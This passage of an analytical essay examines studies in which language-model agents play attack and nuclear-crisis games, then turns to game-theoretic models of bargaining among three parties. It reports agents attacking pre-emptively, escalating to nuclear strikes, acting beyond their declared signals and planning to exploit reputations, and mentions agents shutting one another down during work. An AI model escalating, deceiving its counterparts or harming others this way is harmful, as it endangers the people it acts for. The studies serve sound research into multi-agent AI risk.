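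But this calculation treats four very different models as one average agent. GPT-5 and Gemini pairs already fought in at least 90% of games, so a third agent could add little. Applying the same rule to each model separately gives predicted three-agent war rates of 99% for GPT-5, 97% for Gemini, 88% for GPT-5 Mini and 0% for Sonnet, whose pairs never fought. The average is 71%. The observed rate is ten percentage points higher, a difference of about eight wars, six of them in Sonnet games.

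Copies of one model may not choose independently in general, but they do in the first round of this game because it runs them separately, with no contact. Applied model by model, the rule predicts 78 attacks in the two-agent games and 26 wars in which both agents attacked, close to the actual 79 and 27.

Counting attacks instead of wars gives a cleaner test, because an extra agent does not automatically raise the share of agents that attack. If anything, it should lower that share, since games end sooner and leave less time to attack. In the two-agent games, 25 wars had one attacker and 27 had two, so 79 of 160 agents attacked (49%). In the three-agent games, 14 wars had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three, so 149 of 240 agents attacked (62%). The agents therefore behaved more aggressively in groups of three.

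Sonnet does not explain all of the increase. Its six wars involved between 6 and 18 attacks, so the attack rate among the other three models rose from 66% (79 attacks by 120 agents) to between 73% and 79% (131 to 143 attacks by 180 agents). With samples of this size, a rise to 79% is probably too large to be chance, but a rise to 73% could easily be due to chance.

The table below uses the number of attackers to show where the change lies. Its second column assumes that each model attacked as readily in groups of three as in pairs.

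| Attackers in a three-agent game | Games expected from arithmetic (rounded) | Games observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 15 |
| One | 14 | 14 |
| Two | 24 | 18 |
| Three | 18 | 33 |

More than one agent attacked in 78.5% of the three-agent wars, against 52% of the two-agent wars, which Chupilkin reads as a shift towards broad escalation. Most of this increase also comes from adding a third agent, since unchanged attack rates would already give about 75%. But all three agents attacked in 33 wars, compared with the 18 expected from those rates. Wayman's multipolar wars were also larger but, unlike Chupilkin's, no more frequent.

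The payoffs give agents a reason to attack more readily in groups of three than in pairs. Suppose attacking alone is worth 4, a peaceful round 3, attacking when another also attacks 1, and doing nothing under attack 0. Let V be what an agent expects to gain from later rounds if peace holds, and p the chance that none of the others attacks now. Waiting is worth p(3 + V) and attacking is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, so waiting is better when pV is above 1. If V is 2, p must be above one half, as in the first section's game. With three agents, waiting is therefore better only if each of the others has less than about a 29% chance of attacking, compared with 50% when there are two agents.

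Chupilkin's prompt ranked the outcomes of a round but did not specify whether payoffs add up across rounds, so the models had to guess the size of V. A Sonnet agent reasoned about "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which implies a large V, while a GPT-5 agent attacked in the first round to "avoid the worst payoff". Some of the large differences between models may come from their guesses about V, and a prompt with explicit totals might narrow them.

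### How far the four models can stand for others

The 81.3% is an average over the four models Chupilkin chose, and a different selection would give a different number. Without Sonnet, the war rate rises from 86.7% with two agents to 98.3% with three. With Sonnet alone, it rises from 0% to 30%. A regression that allows for differences between models estimates that the third agent adds 16.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. That standard error reflects random variation between runs of these four models but not the choice of models, and four is too few to estimate how a fifth would behave.

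The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the war rate rose for all four models. It rose by one game in 20 (5 points) for GPT-5 and by two games for Gemini. The Sonnet result is therefore important, since only Sonnet had much room to get worse. If each Sonnet agent had the same small chance of attacking in pairs as in threes, there would be at most about a 4% chance that all of the six or more attacks fell in the three-agent games. That is suggestive, but it comes from 20 games of each kind with one model.

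Sonnet's peacefulness in pairs may not carry over to other settings, since most of Sonnet 4.6's episodes in the coding experiment ended without a truce. Chupilkin's paper identifies the model only as "Sonnet", so it may not be version 4.6. Restraint also had worse consequences in the coding experiment, where an agent that held back would have failed at its operator's task. In the attack game, an agent can hold back for ten rounds and still get its second-best outcome.

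### The first round

Of the 52 wars between two agents, 51 began in the first round, as did 59 of the 65 among three. Agents that attacked in the first round had no record of the others, so their attacks must have come from the payoffs and from whatever they assumed about strangers.

Of the 29 pairs that got through the first round without fighting, only one fought later. Twenty of the 29 were Sonnet pairs, which never fought, so the nine pairs of other models are more informative. Eight of those nine stayed peaceful to the end, which would be very unlikely if they had kept attacking at their first-round rates. For example, two copies of GPT-5 Mini have only a 25% chance of both holding back in the first round, and at that rate only about four pairs in a million would stay at peace for nine more rounds.

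One peaceful round may have been enough to establish trust. But each agent also reread its own earlier choice and reasons before choosing again, and a model that has just explained why it is cooperating may continue to stay consistent, without learning anything about its opponent. Chupilkin could separate the two explanations by removing the agents' own reasoning from the history while still telling them that nobody had attacked.

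Groups of three were more likely than pairs to fight after a peaceful first round. Of the 21 such groups, six fought later, two of them in the tenth round. Nobody had told the agents that the tenth round would be the last, yet one Sonnet agent called it a "natural focal point" for everyone to attack at the end. Readily settling on an obvious option helped the coding agents reach a truce, but it can also help copies of a model guess when peace will break down.

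The first meeting was by far the most dangerous moment for the pairs, but the experiment cannot show whether agents that have fought and made up are safer than strangers. The first attack ends the game, so a group can only build up a peaceful history.

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' written reasons by wording. Precautionary or pre-emptive reasoning rose from 27.9% of entries with two agents to 34.4% with three, while reasoning about the value of cooperation fell from 50.8% to 41.1%. This fits the idea that a third agent increases fear, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A pair that stays at peace for ten rounds writes 20 entries and a pair that fights at once writes two, so the 28 peaceful pairs supplied about 84% of the two-agent entries. The answer format also put the action before the reasoning, so some of the text may justify a choice the model had already made.

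### A known end and public messages

Chupilkin changed two other features of the game, testing both only with pairs of agents. Every condition had exactly ten rounds, but in one condition he told the agents this, and all 80 games in that condition ended in war.

The standard explanation is backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round back to the first. Nothing follows the tenth round, so V is zero and attacking is better whatever the other agent does. In the ninth, each agent knows that both will attack in the tenth, so V is only 1, the value of a mutual attack. Waiting is better only if pV is above 1, which is impossible when V is 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A Gemini agent went through these steps explicitly before it attacked.

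Some pairs did not reason this way, or did not reason all the way back to the first round. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first round. The other 20 pairs stayed at peace for about seven rounds on average, so they typically attacked shortly before the known end. Sonnet never attacked in pairs when the length was unknown, but it fought in all 20 of its games when the length was known. An agent that knows its operator will delete it after one task is in a situation closer to the ten-round games than to the open-ended ones.

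In the other condition the two agents could post public messages, and the war rate fell to 42.5%. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they were free to send and not binding. The rate fell by 40 percentage points for Gemini and 45 for GPT-5 Mini, but by only 5 for GPT-5. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one round ahead, so that nobody had to fear a surprise attack. Others announced that they were attacking immediately.

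Chupilkin credits the messages with helping agents build a shared expectation of peace, but the timing makes that doubtful as an explanation for most of the fall in wars. Each agent returned its choice and its message together, and the other could read the message only from the next round. Yet first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when messages were allowed. The prospect of talking, or simply the description of a public channel in the prompt, must have made the agents more cautious. After the first round, one pair in 47 fought with messages and one in 29 without, so the messages had few wars left to prevent.

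Even if the agents had read each other's promises, they would have had reason to doubt them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in games where players could make public promises and then break them. In one, the volunteer's dilemma, someone has to accept a loss for everyone to benefit. The rate of lying in that game stayed between 35% and 41% for every group size from three to ten, with no trend. But each agent in a larger group depends on more promises. If each promise independently had a 38% chance of being false, an agent would face at least one false promise 38% of the time with one partner and 62% of the time with two. Chupilkin did not test three agents with messages, so his results do not show whether public messages would cancel the effect of adding a third agent.

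### Features missing from the game

In Chupilkin's three-agent games, an agent that attacks does so against the whole group, so it cannot single out the weakest member, and two agents cannot combine against a third. Attacks on the weakest and two-against-one alliances are Mearsheimer's main dangers of multipolarity after the number of pairs. The games also cannot test Deutsch and Singer's arguments, because an agent that cannot choose whom to attack cannot divide its hostility among several rivals, and agents with only one issue between them cannot be opponents on one question and partners on another. The experiment therefore bears on the arguments for two powers but does not test those for more.

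No agent can deter another by threatening to retaliate, because the game ends at the first attack. An attacker loses only the peace it would otherwise have had. Bystanders cannot punish an aggressor or join either side after the attack. The agents are also equally strong, whereas Mearsheimer thought the balance of strength mattered as well as the number of powers, since large gaps between the leading states make war more likely. If the agents were unequal, a third could make the game more peaceful by protecting the weaker of the other two, or less peaceful by tempting the strongest to strike before the other two combined against it.

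Three is also a small group. GPT-5 and Gemini already fought in every three-agent game, so adding more agents could not raise their war rates. A study of larger groups would need a milder game or more peaceful models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compared groups of 4 and 64 in three games about contributing to a common good or restraining its use. It simulated cultural evolution, in which more successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate in all three games and left the groups poor. In groups of 4, cooperation partly survived in two of the three games, because groups that cooperated could outcompete those that did not. These agents could not attack each other, so the result concerns a slow decline in cooperation, whereas nearly all of Chupilkin's wars broke out in the first round.

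## Nuclear crisis games played by language models

In Chupilkin's attack game, the first attack ended everything, so no agent could threaten, retaliate or recover. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a game that allows all three. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had pairs of language models lead opposing nuclear-armed states through crises of up to 40 turns. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

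### How the game worked

State Alpha had the larger nuclear force and State Beta the larger army. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. The models saw a description of each option but not the number Payne had assigned it, which was 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a tactical strike on a military target, 850 for threatening major cities and 1000 for all-out nuclear war.

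A player first had to assess its opponent and predict the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal (its declared intention) and an action, which could differ from the signal. The opponent saw both only on the next turn, so the signal could not warn it of the action in advance.

The player with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won immediately. Actions at 125 or above carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that raised them by one to three steps, and only the player that had the accident knew about it. In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the player with more territory would win. The other nine games had only the 40-turn limit.

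These rules gave players an incentive to strike first. A strike that won enough territory ended the game before the other side could retaliate, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both players launched all-out attacks on the same turn.

### How often the players used nuclear weapons

In 95% of the games, or 20 of 21, at least one player reached 450, the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one reached 850. Press figures are lower. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use and about half for threats of strategic strikes. The press figures are probably lower because they count how often each player reached a level, not how often at least one player in a game did. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of 76%.

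Even the 95% figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because the band from 450 upwards includes the threats at 850 and 950. Payne counts three occasions when a player made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

The rate per decision is much lower than the rate per game. The players made 616 decisions, not counting each game's final turn. By Payne's counts, 268 of these (44%) were at 125 or above, but only 28 (under 5%) were at 450 or above. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice.

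Opponents lowered their own level of escalation after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in his text and 14% (4 of 28) in a table. The difference may be a single case, since 5 of 28 is 18%. He gives no comparable rate for conventional moves, so it is hard to tell whether nuclear threats had any effect.

When players lowered the level, they only reduced the violence, and no player ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but his scoring gave players a good reason to avoid concessions. A concession gave up territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so the rules offered no peace that both players would prefer to winning. In the first section's game, by contrast, peace was everyone's best outcome.

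### How reputations formed

The players had no record of each other's conduct at the start, but Payne gave each a profile of itself and an intelligence assessment of its opponent. The assessment given to Alpha, for example, described Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk.

The players then quickly built up a record of each other's behavior. Each turn, a panel showed the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns and whether they matched. Major betrayals stayed in memory longer, fading by about 15% a turn. The players also had to rate each other's credibility before they moved. Agents that meet in ordinary use may have nobody to keep such a record for them.

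Claude's record was accurate but misleading, because its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but went beyond them 70% of the time in the middle range, from 200 to 500. Its opponents could see this discrepancy in their panels, but Payne found that they did not adapt.

GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually promised moderation and kept its promises, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won six of eight. In one of these, a race for mineral deposits, Claude noted on the last turn that GPT-5.2's signals had matched its actions for five turns, the full length of the panel, and predicted another conventional assault. GPT-5.2, which was behind and had no turns left to recover, used a tactical nuclear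 weapon and won.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation in another game, in which Gemini dismissed its warnings before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. But GPT-5.2's signal on that turn matched the action it chose. Gemini wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to behave as it had on turns when restraint had little downside, even though restraint now meant certain defeat. Chupilkin's agents also became more aggressive when the game had a known end point.

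Accidents distorted reputations further. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no player ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts invited players to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as evidence of character. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit the reckless image an accident had given it.

### When both players were credible

Deterrence theory generally predicts that neither side will challenge the other if both believe each other's threats. Payne's main evidence against this is his self-play games, in which a model played against a copy of itself.

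| Pairing | Credibility of each player | First nuclear step | Length | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | Rising power against declining power |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Test of an alliance |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Race for resources, with a deadline |

The "first nuclear step" on turn 6 of GPT-5.2's game can only be a nuclear signal, because that game never went beyond 125. It was the only game in the tournament without tactical nuclear use. Payne's text describes Claude's turn 4 as nuclear use, but the first strike in that game probably came on turn 5, when one of the Claude players wrote that both sides had entered "nuclear signaling territory" just before it chose multiple tactical strikes.

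Payne calls the Claude game a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats and escalated faster because of them. This makes sense if a threat must come with a promise of restraint. "I will strike if you advance" deters an opponent only if the opponent also believes it will be left alone when it stays put. A player that seems certain to escalate anyway gives its opponent no reason to hold back.

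But each pairing played only one game, and the three games used different scenarios, so differences between them could come from the scenarios rather than the players. The Claude game shows that mutual credibility does not guarantee restraint. It can't show that credibility caused the escalation, since the two GPT-5.2 players were also highly credible and never used a weapon, while the Gemini players had little credibility and took their first nuclear step sooner.

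The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 could also be due to chance. If every pair of copies had a 50% chance of nuclear use, then with one game each, Claude would use nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 would not a quarter of the time. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 is generally restrained, because it also held back against other models when there was no deadline. Testing the credibility trap would take many games per pairing in the same scenario, some of them without the panel that records past signals.

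### Escalation without a trigger

All of Payne's games began in a crisis. The main evidence on what agents do without one comes from an older experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of one model each ran an invented nation for 14 one-day turns. They could send messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences.

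The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one with no initial event, one where a nation had just invaded another, and one where a nation had just launched a cyberattack on another. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
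|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

An invasion raised the average for all five models, but only by one or two points, and the margins of error overlap. A cyberattack raised it for two models and lowered it for three. The average depended far more on the model than on the trigger. Nuclear actions did not become more common after a trigger. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 per run from the neutral start, 0.7 after an invasion and 1.0 after a cyberattack, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took any. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20 per run.

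The neutral start had no triggering event, but it still had sources of conflict. Rivera and colleagues gave each nation a short history and a set of goals, and some nations wanted to change the world order while others wanted to preserve it. The agents could also create triggers for one another during a run. In one run, a GPT-3.5 agent leading Red saw that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. It planned closer defence ties with Orange and Green and a full nuclear attack on Purple "to neutralize their nuclear threat".

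The clearest evidence of escalation without a trigger comes from the first turn, before any nation could respond to another, when average scores were already positive for every model. A positive score is fairly easy to get, because one act of military posturing scores 4 and a peaceful gesture only −2, so a nation that did one of each would count as escalating. Still, these agents did not need an attack to start competing, and all five models increased their military strength over time even though they could have disarmed.

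### A history written into the prompt

Payne's and Rivera's results led Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to expect escalation in their own game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with a long and fierce border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

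The border dispute was present in all three versions, so a history of hostility was not enough by itself to produce nuclear use. It may still have had an effect, which can't be ruled out without a version that omits it. Red's instruction to settle a dispute on its own terms might have depended on there being one. The dispute might also have had a calming effect, by suggesting that the two nations had lived with it for a long time.

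A history written into a game also differs from a shared history of confrontation. It gives an agent an enemy, and so a motive for conflict, but no experience of how that enemy responds to a threat, a concession or a false alarm. In Payne's five-turn panel, players had no earlier quarrel but gained a little experience of each other.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and regard their result as a hypothesis. Unlike Payne's game, theirs assigned no goals and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The menu could matter, because 10 of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear weapons. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effect of the goals from that of the menu. Adding versions with and without the border dispute would also test the effect of the written-in history.

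### Single decisions and human players

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models without an opponent. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a single course of action in each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Actual use was rare, at most 1.9% for any model. By comparison, Payne's players made nuclear-level moves in 44% of their decisions before the final turn. The definitions and most of the models differ between the two studies, but the gap is consistent with League and Dawson's suspicion that much of the escalation comes from the structure of the game.

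The team asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency makes it hard to infer a model's character from one game. It also counts against the idea, raised in the first section, that agents built on the same model might always act alike, since copies would have disagreed on many of these questions.

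Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea, although the rest of the scenario was identical. Models evidently associate a real country's name with what they learned about it in training, so an agent acting for a known state may begin with a reputation even if it has never met its opponent. In some versions, Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, which led three models to recommend nuclear options more often.

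Games with human players are a useful comparison, although none used Payne's rules. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 in which 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led Green State in a crisis with Purple State. The organizers scripted Purple's moves so that it always escalated. One group of players had an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and the other did not.

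At first, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis. After Purple's large conventional attacks in the third round, the uninformed group chose significantly more aggressive military responses, though it still did not use nuclear weapons. Its players argued that a stronger blow would make up for what they did not know. This suggests that ignorance of an opponent may do more harm once fighting has started than before. However, CSIS warns that the sample was small and that players' age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results.

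### Objections to the games

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames are a way to study human judgment and models playing each other provide data only about models. League and Dawson reply that states will increasingly make decisions with AI systems, so how those systems decide is also worth studying. The objection mostly does not apply to the question of whether AI agents can keep the peace among themselves, because answering it requires data about models.

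The models may also have been playing the characters they were assigned. Payne told whichever model led Beta that its leader was unpredictable and dramatic, and players often cited this description to justify bold moves. He illustrates Gemini's strategy with a remark about an "unpredictable reputation" that, according to his own footnote, came from a Claude player leading Beta. Payne answers that each model led both states and kept its own style in either role. This is a good defence of the differences he found between models, but a weaker one of the overall level of escalation, since every game had the same pair of leaders.

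Panda and Reddie take this explanation further. The published literature on nuclear strategy discusses threats, resolve and credibility at length but has much less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat, so models trained on it may reproduce the same imbalance. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. But training on this literature can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 presumably learned from it too and was restrained in games without a deadline.

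The wording of the scenarios may also have affected the results. Players in Payne's First Strike scenario read that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Those in the Regime Survival scenario read that they should consider all options. All three all-out nuclear wars happened in these two scenarios. But the wording did not dictate the outcome. Claude opened one First Strike game by returning to pre-crisis positions because it thought the intelligence might be wrong. On the benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in escalation, though all the models answered the same questions. The results therefore apply to particular models given particular prompts, and a rate such as 95% can't be assumed to hold in a different crisis.

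A model that suspects it is in a game may treat nuclear war as just another move. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the agents may have doubted this because the countries were named after colors. One of Payne's GPT-5.2 players justified its nuclear campaign partly by noting that it was losing "on the only victory metric". Aggression between agents is not confined to games, since Anthropic's math agents shut one another down during ordinary work, but this does not help estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike if it believed the crisis was real.

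### What two players leave out

Third parties appear in Payne's scenarios only as text. In the alliance scenario, players are told that three allies are watching and that backing down will make allies defect, so these allies can push a player only towards escalation. A real ally could also urge restraint, offer to mediate, change sides or join the war late. One of the Claude players justified its tactical strikes by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. With only two players, the game could not test whether other rivals would draw that lesson or would instead unite against a state that used nuclear weapons. CSIS's game included a third country, Green's ally Orange, but Orange was a scripted victim and made no decisions.

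A third power would also change the value of winning. Under Payne's rules, when both sides use tactical nuclear weapons, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces per turn, so after two such turns the winner has 59% left. This hardly matters in a two-player game, because the winner has no one left to face. But if a neighbour that was equally strong before the war had stayed out, the winner would end up much weaker than that neighbour. This might make both sides more cautious about starting a war, or it might give the neighbour a reason to encourage one.

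The attribution problem described in the first section could not arise in Payne's games. After an accident, a player might misjudge whether its opponent had meant to escalate, but it always knew who had escalated.

Payne leaves crises with several parties to future work. Rivera and colleagues' runs had eight nations, but their scores average over all eight and don't show who attacked whom. Every action in those runs had a named target, and the researchers published their data, so anyone could check whether nations tended to attack or defend those already under attack.

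## Why a peaceful bargain can fail when a third party is added

Payne's scoring made one side's gain the other's loss, so no compromise could benefit both players. Real wars destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over, which gives both a reason to settle. Two sides that know each other's strength and can trust each other to keep an agreement always have some settlement that both prefer to war, but under the same conditions three sides may have no settlement that all of them prefer.

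### The bargaining range between two parties

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when war is costly. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it should accept any share above that. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it should accept any division that leaves A less than 0.7. The divisions that give A between 0.5 and 0.7, called the bargaining range, are therefore better for both than war.

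The range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. A shift in the balance of power moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

Rational states may still miss the range because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.65, they demand at least 0.5 and 0.55, which add up to more than there is to divide. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain. If B expects A's chance of winning to reach 0.9 next year, it may fight now, because A could reopen any agreement once it is stronger. A survey by Baliga and Sjostrom traces Schelling's reciprocal fear to the same commitment problem, since that fear can arise when nothing guarantees a lasting peace.

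A shared history of confrontation can help each side judge how strong the other is and whether it keeps its word, but it can't help if no acceptable division exists.

### Two against one

Mearsheimer's warning that two powers can gang up on a third gives the simplest example of such a failure. Three parties share a prize worth 1. Any two can combine, defeat the third with certainty and keep the prize, minus a share c that the war destroys. All three know this, and every agreement is binding. The numbers are illustrative, not Fearon's.

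A pair can get 1 − c by fighting, so peace requires each of the three pairs to hold at least 1 − c between them. The three pairs' holdings must therefore add up to at least 3(1 − c). This sum counts each party's share twice, so it always equals 2, and no division can meet the requirement unless c is at least one third.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a pair that attacks the third party gets 0.8. Equal shares give each pair only 0.67, so A and B would gain by attacking C. C could prevent this by offering B 0.5 and keeping 0.3, which leaves A with 0.2. But A and C would then hold only 0.5 between them, and could get 0.4 each by attacking B. Under any division, some pair holds at most 0.67 and can do better by fighting.

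The bargain fails here because the parties can choose whom to fight and whom to fight beside, not merely because a third party is present. If any war would involve all three, each fighting for itself and losing 0.1 by fighting, equally strong parties would each expect 0.23 from it. Those expectations add up to 0.7, which would leave plenty of acceptable divisions. This is why a third coding agent could make a settlement easier in the calculation about Anthropic's tournament, where each agent fought alone.

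The effect of adding more parties depends on how many it takes to win. If any m of the n parties can defeat the rest, an equal division gives each group of m a share of m/n, and no other division gives the worst-off group more. Peace is therefore possible only if war would destroy at least 1 − m/n of the prize.

| Parties | Destruction needed for peace if any majority can win | Same, if it takes all but one |
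|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | 44% | 11% |

Larger groups are safer if almost everyone has to join an attack for it to succeed, and less safe if a bare majority is enough.

The example assumes that the winners trust each other to divide what they take. If A and B instead expect to fight each other once C is gone, destroying another fifth of what remains, attacking C is worth 0.64 to them together. That is less than the 0.67 they hold under equal shares, so peace is possible. Distrust between potential allies protects the third party. A record of dealing honestly with each other would remove that protection, so in this case a shared history between two of the parties makes the group less stable.

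### Threats that can be bought off only one at a time

Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, found the same difficulty in a whole society dividing its wealth. The society could split along many lines, such as class, region or religion, and any of the resulting groups can fight everyone else for control of the wealth. Ray assumes complete information and lets society commit to any pattern of payments.

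In one version of Ray's model, society consists of ten equal groups. If one group rebels, its members each fight three times as hard as their opponents, because they would share the winnings among fewer people. The group has a 25% chance of victory, and after subtracting its effort, the rebellion is worth about 16% of society's wealth to it. The fight would waste about 19% of that wealth, so society could afford to pay one group 16% not to rebel. But paying all ten groups would take 156% of its wealth.

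Ray calls threats "balanced" if the groups can be given weights so that the weights of the groups containing any one person add up to 1. In the coalition example, each pair gets a weight of one half, since each party belongs to two pairs. If the threats aren't balanced, some people may be essential to every attack, and society can keep the peace by giving them a large share. Suppose B and C could not defeat A, so only pairs including A could win. Giving A 0.8 of the prize and the other two 0.1 each would then satisfy everyone, though it would not be very fair.

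Ray reaches the opposite result for public goods, such as a state religion, which everyone in a group can enjoy without using them up. Small groups lose their extra motivation because winners no longer get a larger share when there are fewer of them. Some peaceful arrangement always exists if the opponents of each group also form a united group and money can compensate the losers. Ray acknowledges that money often can't compensate people for losing a culture or religion.

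### Gallop's three-player model

In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) also assumes full information and binding agreements, but his three players disagree about a policy instead of dividing a prize. The policy is a point on a line. Player 1 wants 0, player 3 wants a point at the far end, and player 2 wants something in between. Each player's loss is the distance from its preferred point to the final policy, plus the cost of any war it fights.

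In Gallop's model, a neutral rule determines the proposal, as a mediator who cared only about peace might, so that the result doesn't depend on who proposes first. If some policies would satisfy everyone, the proposal is the median of them. Otherwise it is player 2's preferred policy. Each player then accepts the proposal or attacks another player, and all three choose simultaneously. If only two end up fighting, the third decides whether to join. A fighter's chance of victory is its share of the fighters' combined strength, and the winner imposes its preferred policy on everyone, including a player that stayed out.

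One of Gallop's numerical examples shows how this can lead to war:

| | Preferred policy | Strength | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If players 1 and 3 were alone, each would expect a loss of 0.6 from war, with 0.5 from the average distance and 0.1 from the fighting itself. Both would accept any policy between 0.4 and 0.6.

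With player 2 present, player 1 could respond to a proposal of 0.5 by attacking player 2. Losing that war would do player 1 little harm, because player 2 would set the policy at 0.1. Player 3 would join the war, since otherwise it would have no chance of winning. The average result of the three-way war is a policy of 0.26. Including the costs of war, player 1 expects to lose 0.36, so it rejects any policy above that. Player 3 still rejects anything below 0.4, because war is too costly for player 2 to join if player 3 attacks player 1. No policy is acceptable to both players, even though nobody is misinformed and nobody would break an agreement.

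The rule therefore proposes 0.1, and player 3 prefers to attack player 1. Player 1 does best by attacking player 2 at the same time, because a three-way war is better for it than fighting player 3 alone. This result is odd, since a real state would ask a strong, like-minded neighbour for help. It follows from Gallop's assumption that in a three-way war everyone fights everyone.

A third player can also keep the peace by threatening to join a war. In another of Gallop's examples, the players are equally strong and player 2 wants 0.5. If player 3 were going to stay out, player 1 would attack player 2 rather than accept anything above 0.375, while player 3 insists on at least 0.4. But player 3 would join, which makes attacking less attractive to player 1, so player 1 accepts anything up to 0.625. Gallop compares this with the Taiwan Strait, where he thinks China tolerates moderate policies because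 it expects the United States to defend Taiwan.

A mistaken belief can therefore keep the peace. If player 3 in the first example wrongly believed that player 2 would join a war against it, player 3 would accept a policy of 0.3, and so would the others. Gallop argues more generally that uncertainty may be the only hope for peace when no real bargain exists. A record showing that player 2 had stayed out of earlier wars would remove that hope.

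### What raises and lowers the risk

With two players, the proposal has to be better than two possible attacks, one by each side. With three, each player has two possible targets, so the proposal has to be better than six attacks, and with five it has to be better than 20. In his doctoral dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (2015), Gallop extended the model to any number of players and found that the result held and often became stronger.

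He also reports that militarized disputes with more than two states have a 15% chance of becoming wars, compared with 2% for those with exactly two. This is weaker evidence, because serious disputes attract more participants, which could produce the same gap even if adding a state had no effect on the chance of war.

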